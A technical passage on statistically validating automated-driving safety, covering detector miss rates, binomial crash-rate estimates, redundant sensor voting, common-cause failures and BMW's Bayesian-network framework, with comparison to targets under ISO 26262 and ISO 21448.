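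The team can also use the first result to set the threshold for the second test. If the first test finds only 50 objects in 10,000 km, the bound on the trigger rate drops to 0.0066 per km. The detector is then allowed to miss one object in 660, and 2,400 encounters are enough for the second test.

Betschinske and colleagues describe the same split for unintended braking. The trigger is a false prediction of a collision, which only sometimes makes the vehicle brake. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, a limit of one unintended braking in 20 million km becomes a limit of one false prediction in 200,000 km, which takes far less driving to check. But someone still has to establish the one-in-100 figure. One proposal is to run the new software on recordings from an earlier vehicle generation. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the developer must then show that false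 predictions are distributed the same way in both data sets, and they know of no established method for correcting the estimate if the distributions differ.

The miss rate in the product is per encounter, but detector tests measure misses per frame. Vaicenavicius and colleagues connect the two rates with a sufficient and a necessary condition. Suppose the vehicle has five frames in which to detect an object and may miss one object in 1,000. It misses the object only if the detector fails in all five frames, which cannot happen more often than a failure in any single frame. A miss rate of 0.001 in just one of the frames is therefore sufficient, regardless of how the misses depend on each other.

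For the necessary condition, they assume that misses are independent, so the five miss rates multiply. A detector with the same miss rate in every frame must then stay below the fifth root of 0.001, or 25%. One that misses 30% of frames fails even under this favourable assumption, so a small test is enough to reject it. A detector that misses 10% of frames meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and single-frame tests cannot show whether it is safe enough. Independence is not strictly the most favourable case, because misses that tended to alternate with detections would be safer, but that pattern is unlikely when successive frames show nearly the same view.

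### Fourteen missed frames

The PointPillars case study by Salay and colleagues covers a detector in this middle range. A vehicle driving through a small city at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The test frames come from KITTI, a public data set recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. Salay and colleagues count only missed detections and assume that the vehicle gets the stopped car's position and speed right whenever the detector finds it.

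At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the vehicle should begin braking 34.7 metres from the stopped car. Comfortable braking at 2.01 m/s² then stops it 4 metres short of the car. If the vehicle loses track of the car, it may stop braking and even accelerate, at up to 3.02 m/s². Salay and colleagues used a physical model and simulations to find the shortest loss of tracking that makes a crash unavoidable. It lasts 0.48 seconds and starts when the vehicle is 19.65 metres from the car.

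A hand calculation agrees with this. With 19.65 metres left, the vehicle has slowed to 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 metres left. Emergency braking at 2.86 m/s² needs 15.4 metres, so any longer interruption would end in a collision.

The detector processes ten frames per second, so the interruption lasts five frames. The vehicle keeps braking through the first misses because a tracking program retains the detected car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames. The longest approach, from 40 km/h to a standstill, lasts 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. Salay and colleagues define the dangerous pattern as 14 or more misses in an approach, consecutive or not.

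### The published calculation

If misses are independent and each frame has a miss rate p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of the pattern:

```
P(14 or more misses) = Σ (l = 14 to 55)  C(55, l) × p^l × (1 − p)^(55 − l)
```

Salay and colleagues calculate this separately for normal scenes and for crowded ones, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. They use the upper end of a 99% interval for each miss rate and for each share of scenes:

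| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (p) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Product of the last two rows | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two products add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, so at most about one approach in 10,000 contains the dangerous pattern. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450 ends such an approach, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. They also assume that the pattern always leads to a crash:

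```
crash rate = 0.0022 × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵) × 1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state
```

A state is 0.1 seconds of driving, the time between two frames. The total for the detector also includes the unknown remainder γres.

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the result, although they make up about 3.5% of all scenes. Salay and colleagues treated them separately because they expected more misses there, but the detector missed slightly fewer. The contribution is large because 67 frames give a wide interval and the binomial formula magnifies any difference in p. Raising p from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses 179 times as likely. Pooling all 1,546 frames would have cut the final figure almost tenfold, to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, but it would also have hidden a real weakness in crowded scenes if there was one.

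### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Salay and colleagues did not publish the following checks. Each one changes a single assumption and leaves the rest of their calculation as it was:

| Assumption changed | Crash rate per state | Compared with the published figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| A crash needs nine misses in a row | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 18,000 times lower |
| Share of crowded scenes taken from frames with a car ahead | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 times higher |
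| Exact interval for the crowded frames | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 times higher |
| All misses in an approach occur together | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 700 times higher |
| Misses come in groups of exactly 14 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,800 times higher |

The change in the share of crowded scenes is the least important. Salay and colleagues took the share from the whole data set, but the template requires the share within the scenario. Of the 1,546 frames with a car ahead, 67 (4.3%) are crowded, which raises the upper bound from 4.3% to 5.7%.

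The exact interval matters more. As the previous section showed, it raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.110 to 0.154 for three misses in 67 frames. With the higher bound, the probability of 14 or more misses in a crowded scene rises from 0.2% to 3.7%, and crowded scenes contribute more than 99% of the result.

More data would also help most here. With ten times as many crowded frames and the same miss rate, the exact bound would drop to about 0.070 and the crash rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a hundredth of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. More frames of normal scenes would reduce the result by less than 1%. A better estimate of how often crowded scenes occur would also help little, since it could lower their share only from 4.3% to the observed 3.5%.

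Dependence between frames has the largest effect. If the detector either finds a car in every frame or misses it in every frame, the probability of 14 misses is simply the miss rate. The weighted sum becomes

```
0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070
```

instead of 0.0001. Even this is not the worst case. The same number of misses could be spread over more approaches, with exactly 14 in each, which would be just enough for a crash. The dangerous share of approaches would then be 55/14, or 3.9 times, as large.

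Salay and colleagues concede that the independence assumption fails for unusual cars. Even very few such cars change the result, because the published crash rate doubles if the detector misses one stopped car in 10,000 throughout the approach.

The published figure does, however, rest on a very cautious assumption about which sequences of misses are dangerous. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so 14 misses scattered over 5.5 seconds would be harmless. If misses are independent, nine in a row are extremely rare, and the crash rate falls to 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. But the figure also rests on a very optimistic assumption about how often misses cluster. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is neither an upper bound nor a best estimate.

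Recordings of complete approaches would resolve this directly, because they show how misses follow one another, which testing more single frames cannot do. About 30,000 independent approaches without a dangerous sequence would show, with 95% confidence, that such sequences occur in at most one approach in 10,000. If there were a stopped car every 500 metres, this would take 15,000 km of driving. The real distance would be longer, since a car is not waiting at every junction, but a small test fleet could still cover it.

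### Do misses cluster?

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby time steps as "highly correlated". In one of their examples, also from KITTI, a lidar detector loses a distant car ahead for three time steps and then finds it again. They suggest that the detector missed the car because it was far away and its black surface absorbs laser light. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, the chance of three in a row would be 1 in 8,000.

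The same assumption can cause errors inside the vehicle. Motro and Ghosh consider a tracker that assigns a 99.9% probability to the car's existence before the three misses. If it treats the misses as independent, that probability falls to 11%, and the tracker may discard a car that is still there. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

One car is weak evidence of how common such gaps are, and their wider experiment found only a small benefit from modelling them. Allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. However, the tracker already accounted for cars hidden behind other objects. The score is also averaged over all vehicles, so it barely reflects the rare cases that matter for a crash rate, in which a detector misses a car for several seconds.

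Simulations support the view that the length of a gap in detection matters more than the average miss rate. In the car-following tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead helped prevent collisions only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. In *PEM* (2023), Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues therefore criticise standard accuracy scores for ignoring when errors occur and how long they last.

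### The same scenario without the binomial step

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car scenario with the YOLOv5 camera detector and images from BDD100K. They grouped the images by weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable. For the remaining groups, the miss rate per frame was 0.232, including an allowance for sampling error.

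Their paper describes the same 14 missed frames, but they do not use that number in the calculation. They multiply the per-frame miss rate directly by the exposure of 0.0022 and get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than 2,000 times the PointPillars figure. Most of this difference comes from the method. If all misses in an approach occurred together, the PointPillars figure would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so on the same basis the camera detector is only about three times worse.

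Leaving out the binomial step is usually cautious at low miss rates, but not at a miss rate of 0.232. An approach of 55 frames would contain about 13 misses on average, and if misses were independent, 40% of approaches would contain 14 or more. The formula used for PointPillars would therefore give 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the published result.

### Rules for combining bounds

Along a single chain of events, the probabilities multiply, provided each is conditional on everything before it. ISO 21448 has an example that works backwards from a limit on harm to a permitted rate of hazardous behaviour:

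```
limit on harm = rate of behaviour × P(exposure | behaviour)
                × P(not controllable | exposure)
                × P(severe | not controllable)
```

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object to the assumption that each of the last two factors depends only on the step immediately before it. The chance of a severe injury may also depend on what the vehicle did, since swerving into oncoming traffic is likely to hurt people more than braking too late in a queue. A single average chance for all uncontrollable situations would then be too low for some behaviours.

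They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. In their example, slabs of ice lie on the roof of a lorry ahead. An ADS may follow too closely because it cannot see the ice properly, or it may make a poor evasive manoeuvre when the ice falls. In both cases the ice can hit the vehicle and injure the people inside. If the developer applied the formula to each behaviour separately and allowed each the full limit, the total could be twice the limit. Putze and colleagues therefore add up all the chains:

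```
P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

T = triggering condition
B = hazardous behaviour
E = hazardous event
```

As in ISCaP, the sum is exact if the chains cannot occur together and an upper bound if they can. Putze and colleagues note that subtracting the overlaps gives a tighter figure but requires more validation, because someone then has to measure how often the chains occur together. The inequality holds only if the list of chains is complete, so a safety case still needs a remainder like ISCaP's γres.

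*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) arranges the same two operations as a probability tree. It splits driving into speed ranges, and one refinement also splits by the speed of the vehicle ahead, because missing a slow vehicle is more dangerous when the ADS is driving fast. Engineers multiply the values along each branch and add the products.

Putze and colleagues' third objection is that the standard's example takes the conditional probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. An ADS that drives only in traffic jams, or mostly on motorways, will have a lorry ahead of it more often than the average car does. A developer who takes exposure from general traffic data therefore has to justify that choice or measure exposure again with the new system.

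Upper bounds can replace the true values in these sums and products because increasing any term increases the result. The bounds must all hold at once, and the union bound used for the braking example gives a minimum joint confidence for any number of them. The PointPillars calculation has three 99% intervals, two for miss rates and one for the share of crowded scenes, so if the intervals are accurate, the joint confidence is at least 97%. That figure accounts only for sampling error. The exposure of 0.0022 is an assumption without an interval, and no confidence level covers the possibility that misses are dependent.

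Joint confidence requires longer tests in a large tree. With 100 leaf claims at 99% each, the union bound guarantees no joint confidence, because the permitted errors add up to 100%. For a joint confidence of 95%, each claim needs 99.95%. A test without failures must then be about 2.5 times as long as for a single claim at 95%, because the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.6/n instead of 3/n. A team can also divide the 5% unevenly and give more of it to the claims that are hardest to test.

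## How do redundant sensors and shared causes of failure change the figure?

A vehicle with several kinds of sensor can be much safer than a vehicle with only one, because it fails to react only when more than one sensor misses the same obstacle. How much safer it is depends on whether the misses are independent. BMW's framework, described by Werling and colleagues, relies on this kind of redundancy. The framework underpinned the development, release and regulatory approval of BMW's traffic-jam system. The paper's examples are simplified and use unrealistic numbers, so they explain the method but do not show how safe the system is.

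### Two votes out of three

In the main example, the partly blocked lane, a car has stopped between two lanes. The ADS is allowed to fail to react in at most one such encounter in two million. The proposed design has three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar. Each channel tracks objects and requests emergency braking if one of them is in the vehicle's lane and closer than a safe distance. The vehicle brakes when at least two channels request it. A separate comfort channel does the ordinary driving, and the vote matters only if that channel does not respond sufficiently.

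Requiring two votes is a compromise between missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose each channel misses 0.2% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.2% of comparable situations without one. If all errors are independent, the results are:

| Votes needed to brake | Real obstacle missed | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Two of three | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
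| Three of three | 6 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the paper's first calculation, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. The Bayesian estimates of their failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if any two channels fail:

```
p = p1 × p2 + p1 × p3 + p2 × p3 − 2 × p1 × p2 × p3
  = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵
```

The last term corrects the sum, because the three products count a failure of all three channels three times instead of once. Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box, so knowing the design reduces the testing about a hundredfold.

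The partly blocked lane has the same test results. Even with independent failures, the vote would fail with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper's misprinted estimates, which are ten times too low, would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and appear to meet the limit. To meet the limit, each channel may fail in at most one of 2,450 encounters. About 10,000 encounters without a failure in any channel would show this with 95% confidence, while a direct test of the vote would need 6 million.

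A detection rate of 99.96% per encounter is demanding, since Popov and colleagues cite a range of 80% to 99% per object for a good learned perception device. With three independent channels at 99%, the vote would fail in 3 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, 600 times the limit. Per-object detection rates usually include objects that are far away or partly hidden, though, so a channel may detect a nearby car much more reliably.

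### When failures have a shared cause

Werling and colleagues assume in their first analysis that the sensors fail independently, because they work on different physical principles. An average channel fails in 0.2% of encounters. If 1% of those failures also affected the other two channels, shared failures would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the vote's failure probability and nearly triple it.

This is a simple version of the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The effect on the example is:

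| Share of failures common to all three channels (β) | Probability that the vote fails | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 times |
| 5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 15% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 28 times |

Making each channel more reliable also helps less when failures are shared. Halving each channel's failure rate reduces the independent part of the total to a quarter, but the shared part only to a half. Adding a fourth sensor would not reduce the shared part if the new sensor were affected by the same causes.

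Field data from another industry suggest that the assumed 1% is low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They recommend β values of 11% to 20% for valves, gas detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook, and conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. Their figures are for groups of similar components, and a camera, a lidar and a radar may well have less in common than two gas detectors. But engineers designing a new vehicle have no such records. In the design phase, engineers normally set β by answering a set of questions (Rahimi and Rausand, 2013, *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures…*), so the value is largely a judgement.

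Channels can also fail together when no single fault disables them all. Suppose that in 1% of encounters conditions are bad and each channel fails 10% of the time, while in the rest each fails 0.1% of the time. Each channel's average failure rate is still 0.2%. Even if the channels fail independently within each group of encounters, the vote fails in 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters, 24 times the rate calculated from the averages. Nearly all of these failures happen in the bad conditions.

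Some common causes are physical. For example, radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background. The partly blocked lane scenario always includes a stationary car, so Werling and colleagues estimate each channel's performance for that scenario. These estimates account for the car being stationary, but not for factors that vary between encounters, such as the car's angle.

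A common cause can also weaken different layers of protection at once. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and, by making the road slippery, lengthens the distance the vehicle needs to stop. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and the sensors detect an obstacle dangerously late in 2% of encounters in rain and 0.1% in dry weather. Suppose also that late detection causes a collision on a wet road but not on a dry one. Multiplying the average rate of late detection by the 10% chance of a wet road gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per encounter. The correct figure is 2 × 10⁻³, about seven times as high. Excluding rain from the ODD, as the traffic-jam system in the paper does, removes most of this effect.

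Slippery roads can also defeat a fallback. If the steering control fails, the vehicle is supposed to brake to a stop, but the poor grip that may have caused the failure will also lengthen the braking distance. With lorries, the chance of an error is linked to the severity of its outcome, because their length can make them hard to track and a collision with one may have different consequences from a collision with a car.

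Other causes lie in the software and its development. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy may not help when a fault arises before the vehicle combines its sensor data. Its examples include frozen frames, delays, and calibration faults that shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. In BMW's example, all three channels also depend on the vehicle's estimates of its lane and its own speed. Werling and colleagues leave the uncertainty in both estimates out of the calculation for simplicity.

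Networks trained on the same data may learn the same mistakes. BMW's example therefore uses separate training data for each channel, and engineers check the shared training and evaluation tools for errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tested how much separate data helps. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects and measured the correlation between each pair's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Separate training data reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.73 to 0.65 for objects. Different network designs and starting values made almost no difference.

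For two channels with the same small failure probability, the correlation has almost the same effect as β, so a correlation of 0.58 would remove most of the benefit of redundancy. But these were simple networks with error rates of roughly 10% to 30%, and both networks in each pair saw the same image. Gottschalk and colleagues also simulated different sensors by giving networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. The correlation fell further, but the errors did not become independent. They caution that the results do not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar. The experiments are good evidence that separate training data alone do not make errors independent, but they do not reliably indicate how strongly errors would be correlated in a real vehicle.

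### Measuring what affects each channel

BMW's framework is meant to model common causes explicitly instead of using a single β. Engineers first define safety performance variables, which are random quantities that describe how far a component may deviate from its requirements. For each sensor channel in the example, the variable is the distance at which the channel first locates the stopped car accurately enough. For the brakes, it is an error in the vehicle's position during braking, modelled as a delay.

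Detection distance is a continuous variable because a late detection is better than none. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs about 28 metres to stop. If the three channels detect the car at 40, 22 and 15 metres, the second detection completes the vote at 22 metres. The vehicle still hits the car, but at about 33 km/h. A pass/fail test at 28 metres would treat two channels as failed and the impact speed as 60 km/h.

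These variables cover only performance limits such as late detections. The framework relies on the methods in ISO 26262 for software bugs and hardware faults, so its rate of harm does not include them. The calculation also assumes that the safety checks and the voter work exactly as specified, on the grounds that they are simple.

In the next step, factor screening, engineers look for conditions that affect the performance variables. Specialists list possible factors and their ranges, a team tests combinations of them on a track, and a regression estimates the effect of each factor. The team records the raw sensor data so that it can run later software versions on the same data.

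The paper compares two designs for these experiments. The factors are the car's sideways offset (0.5 or 1.5 metres), its angle (0° or 30°), the speed of the approaching vehicle (8 or 17 m/s) and rain (none or 3 mm per hour). The first design starts with every factor at its low value and raises one at a time. This gives five combinations, each tested 20 times, or 100 runs. The second is a factorial design that tests all 16 combinations six times each, or 96 runs.

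The one-at-a-time runs revealed the effects of offset and speed but not of the car's angle. The factorial runs revealed all three, as well as an interaction between angle and speed. Their confidence intervals were also about a third narrower, because every run contributes to the estimate for every factor. In the one-at-a-time design, each estimate compares only 20 runs with another 20.

Werling and colleagues generated the results from a known formula, which explains the miss:

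```
y = 3 + x1 − 2 × x2 + 3 × x3 − 2 × x2 × x3 + noise

y  = detection result (no physical unit)
x1 = offset, x2 = angle, x3 = speed
each x is −1 at its low value and +1 at its high value
```

At low speed, x3 is −1, so the two terms containing the angle cancel exactly. At high speed, they add up to −4 × x2, the largest effect in the formula. The one-at-a-time design tested the angle only at low speed, so repeating the tests would not have revealed its effect, however many times they were run. The exact cancellation is specific to this artificial example, but it is quite plausible that a factor would matter mainly at high speed.

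A full factorial design with ten two-level factors would need 1,024 combinations, so engineers test a selection, assuming that a few factors and simple interactions usually explain most of the variation. This assumption works better for typical detection distances than for rare joint failures, which may need an unusual combination of conditions. As a partial safeguard, Werling and colleagues keep any weak factor that affects several channels, since it may matter for the vote even if it hardly matters for each channel, but screening still cannot find a factor that nobody has listed.

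### The Bayesian network

The team next combines the factors and performance variables in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects, together with a probability distribution for each variable given the ones that point to it. Multiplying these distributions gives the joint distribution of all the variables. For the partly blocked lane, the arrows run roughly as follows:

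```
speed, offset and angle       →  three detection distances
detection distances, speed,
  braking error and overlap   →  collision speed
collision speed, overlap
  and mass of stopped vehicle →  injury
```

The network shows common causes. Speed affects all three detection distances and the braking distance, so a simulated encounter at high speed is worse in several ways at once.

The factors may be related. In the example's fleet data, stopped cars with a larger offset tend to extend further into the lane. The team describes this relationship with a copula, a function that specifies how variables vary together, separately from the distribution of each one. The team fits a distribution to each factor, converts every measurement to its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates the correlations on a transformed scale. The correlation between offset and overlap is 0.24, and most of the others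 are close to zero.

The example uses a Gaussian copula, which needs only one correlation for each pair of factors. But for any correlation below 1, the dependence weakens towards the extremes. If extreme values of two factors tend to occur together on the road, the simulation will produce too few of these encounters. Checking the fit against the bulk of the data would hardly reveal the problem.

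A network also lets the team combine data sets that do not share all their variables. BMW's fleet data in the example omit the stopped vehicle's mass but record whether it is a car (72% of cases) or a lorry (28%). The team can therefore take the distribution of masses for each type from another source.

Werling and colleagues fit a formula to the logarithm of detection distance, using offset, angle and speed. In their example, the formula explains about 48% of the variation for one sensor, and the simulation treats the rest as independent noise. This is a weak point because the unexplained variation may have common causes that nobody has measured, such as dirt on the stopped car or an unusual shape. If so, the simulated channels will detect the car late in the same encounter less often than the real ones. Werling and colleagues note that the unexplained errors of different variables can be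 correlated and suggest describing them with another copula, which requires recordings in which all the channels observe the same encounters.

The last part of the network turns a collision into a probability of injury. The change in each vehicle's speed depends on the masses. If a two-tonne vehicle hits a stationary car of 1.5 tonnes at 40 km/h and the two move on together, its own speed changes by 17 km/h and the car's by 23 km/h. If it hits a 20-tonne lorry, the changes are 36 and 4 km/h. Published accident models give the injury probability for each vehicle, and the team combines them:

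```
P(injury in either vehicle) = A + B − A × B

A = probability of injury in the ADS vehicle
B = probability of injury in the stopped vehicle
```

### Simulating the injuries

The network has too many variables for a direct calculation, so the framework uses Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random encounter, starting with the variables that don't depend on any others, then calculates the collision speed and the probability of injury. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

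In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour. That is about seven times the rate for human drivers in the paper's illustration, so the design fails on this scenario alone.

If the channels fail independently, two of them miss the car completely in only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, which can account for at most a fifth of the injuries. Most injuries must therefore come from late braking, in encounters where at least two channels respond too late. Counting only complete misses would have underestimated the rate of harm at least fivefold.

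The interval covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running a million encounters would narrow it to about a third of its width, but would not correct a missing common cause or a wrong injury model. Averaging injury probabilities instead of counting simulated injuries already makes the interval about four times narrower. For much rarer outcomes, or when the simulation runs the full driving software, engineers need methods that generate more dangerous encounters and then correct for their increased frequency.

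In the example, a sensitivity analysis shows that the vehicle's initial speed contributes most to the risk and that more accurate braking control would help little. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the car at shorter distances and the vehicle needs more room to stop. Speed is therefore a common cause that limits the benefit of the vote.

Werling and colleagues reject two obvious remedies. Removing the filter for brief sensor signals would eliminate much of the delay, but the vehicle would brake unnecessarily more often. Lowering the top speed would make the system available too rarely. They then find in fleet data that cars stop between the lanes because traffic in the next lane is congested, so they limit how much faster the vehicle may drive than the traffic beside it, choosing the limit to keep the total risk within the permitted level. The example gives no simulated rate for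 the changed system, so readers cannot check how much the limit helps.

The analysis can also guide further testing. Where data are scarce, engineers start with cautious assumptions and replace those that contribute most to the estimated risk. Werling and colleagues warn that cautious assumptions do not always produce a cautious result. They also note that making the vehicle react more readily in one dangerous scenario may cause more false reactions during the rest of the drive, so a team has to consider the scenarios together.

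### Redundancy under ISO 26262

The vote counts for less under ISO 26262 than in the simulation. The standard allows redundant elements to each have a lower integrity level than the requirement they jointly fulfil, but only if they are sufficiently independent and each meets the original requirement by itself. A channel that fails once in 500 encounters cannot by itself meet a limit of one in two million. All three channels in the example therefore keep the original level, ASIL B, even though the vote prevents a bug in a single channel from causing missed or false braking.

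Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could accept a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact, based on agreed assumptions. The current rule is stricter, but it gives some protection if the channels are less independent than the engineers believe. Less rigorous development could introduce the same bug into several channels, for instance through shared code.

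Their other criticisms concern the acceptable risk, which ISO 26262 never states as a number. The standard assesses each hazard separately, however many there are, while a positive risk balance limits the total risk. The standard's ratings also tend to become stricter when people use the system for more hours a year, although a per-hour comparison with human drivers does not depend on usage.

For the partly blocked lane, the ISO 26262 rating is less strict than the calculated limit, which allows the ADS to fail to react at most once in 100 million hours. That rate is on the border between the two strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. ISO 26262 rates the same requirement ASIL B, the second lowest of its four levels, because the situation is uncommon. Werling and colleagues propose linking the ISO 26262 levels to failure rates, as IEC 61508 does,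 and setting the acceptable risk separately.

### Monitoring after release

The framework continues after the vehicle goes on sale, because the team may have overlooked a scenario or traffic may change. In one example, a team analyses every emergency stop in the fleet around the clock. The system makes these stops when the driver does not take over or when it detects a fault. If the stops cluster on a stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there.

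Werling and colleagues report that the product is operating "within the expected norms" but publish no rates. Confirming the target of fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour with 95% confidence from injury data alone would require 20 million hours without a severe injury. If 10,000 vehicles each used the system for 100 hours a year, that would take 20 years. More frequent events, such as emergency stops, can reveal a problem much sooner, but they are only indirect evidence of the injury rate.

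Field data can also change how the vehicle drives. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos et al., 2022) estimates exposure and perception failures from the operation of earlier versions, then calculates the highest speed at which the safety claim still holds. Because the calculation uses confidence limits, a vehicle with little data has to drive more slowly and may drive faster as evidence accumulates. This method would suit BMW's example, in which the risk depends mostly on speed.

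BMW may now collect such data more slowly. The traffic-jam system is Level 3, meaning that it drives by itself in limited conditions but may ask the driver to take over. BMW is not offering it in the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Mercedes is also giving up Level 3 for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*.

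### Measuring joint failures

The hardest quantity to estimate is how often the channels fail together. In the example with 0, 1 and 2 misses, the paper does not say whether any of the misses coincided. If none did, the 1,000 encounters show only that the vote fails in at most 0.3% of cases, with 95% confidence. This bound is about 270 times the calculated rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole difference comes from assuming that the channels fail independently.

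Testing the assumption takes about as much data as redundancy was supposed to save. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how many observations a team needs to show that the correlation between two channels is low enough. For a limit of one joint failure in two million encounters, their formula gives about 5.4 million encounters, close to the 6 million needed for a direct test. The two figures are close because the safety claim limits how often joint failures occur, so measuring their frequency amounts to testing the claim directly.

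Even a weak correlation between channels greatly increases the amount of testing needed. In the paper's most favourable calculation for fatal accidents, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two channels, the number falls to 52 million if they are independent, but only to 37 billion if their correlation is 0.01.

A fleet cannot easily supply the missing data on simultaneous failures. When one channel misses a car that the other two detect, the vehicle records the disagreement, so monitoring can provide good estimates of how often single channels fail. If all three miss the car, there is no disagreement to record, and the failure is discovered only through something else, such as a collision or a person reviewing the recording.

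Staged tests are more efficient when engineers know the common cause. In the earlier example, the vote fails in 2.8% of encounters in bad conditions, which make up 1% of all encounters. About 110 tests in those conditions would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 10,600 ordinary encounters. Engineers can then weight the measured failure rate by the frequency of those conditions and add it to the sum.

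A team can use β to allow for unknown shared causes. If β is 11%, the lowest value Hauge and colleagues recommend for any group of oil and gas equipment, each channel may fail in at most one of 220,000 encounters for the vote to meet BMW's limit. Showing this for all three channels with 95% confidence takes about 900,000 encounters without a failure. That is fewer than the 6 million needed for a direct test, but 90 times the 10,000 needed if the channels were independent.

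## How is the combined figure compared with the target?

Once engineers have an upper confidence bound on the vehicle's rate of harm, they compare it with the target at the top of the argument. The distance between the two is the residual margin, which they can state as a difference or as a ratio:

```
difference = target − upper bound
ratio      = target / upper bound
```

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour and the bounds for all the analysed scenarios add up to 4 × 10⁻⁸. Because rates add up, the difference of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour is the most harm that scenarios outside the analysis can cause without the vehicle missing the target. The target is 2.5 times the combined bound, so the bound could be too low by a factor of 2.5 before the vehicle missed the target.

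If the bound exceeds the target, the difference is negative and the ratio is below 1. In BMW's example of the partly blocked lane, the upper end of the simulation's interval is 1.34 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour. The target is the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the difference is −1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the ratio is 0.11. To meet the target, the system would have to become nine times safer in this scenario, even if it injured nobody in any other scenario.

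The comparison is valid only if the combined figure and the target measure the same harm in the same unit. A bound on crashes can be compared with a limit on severe injuries only after it is multiplied by the chance that a crash causes a severe injury. Converting an hourly rate to a rate per kilometre depends on speed, so 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per km at 60 km/h but 5 × 10⁻⁹ per km at 30 km/h. The driving conditions also have to match, so a target for a traffic-jam system that is based on human driving has to use the human rate in traffic jams.

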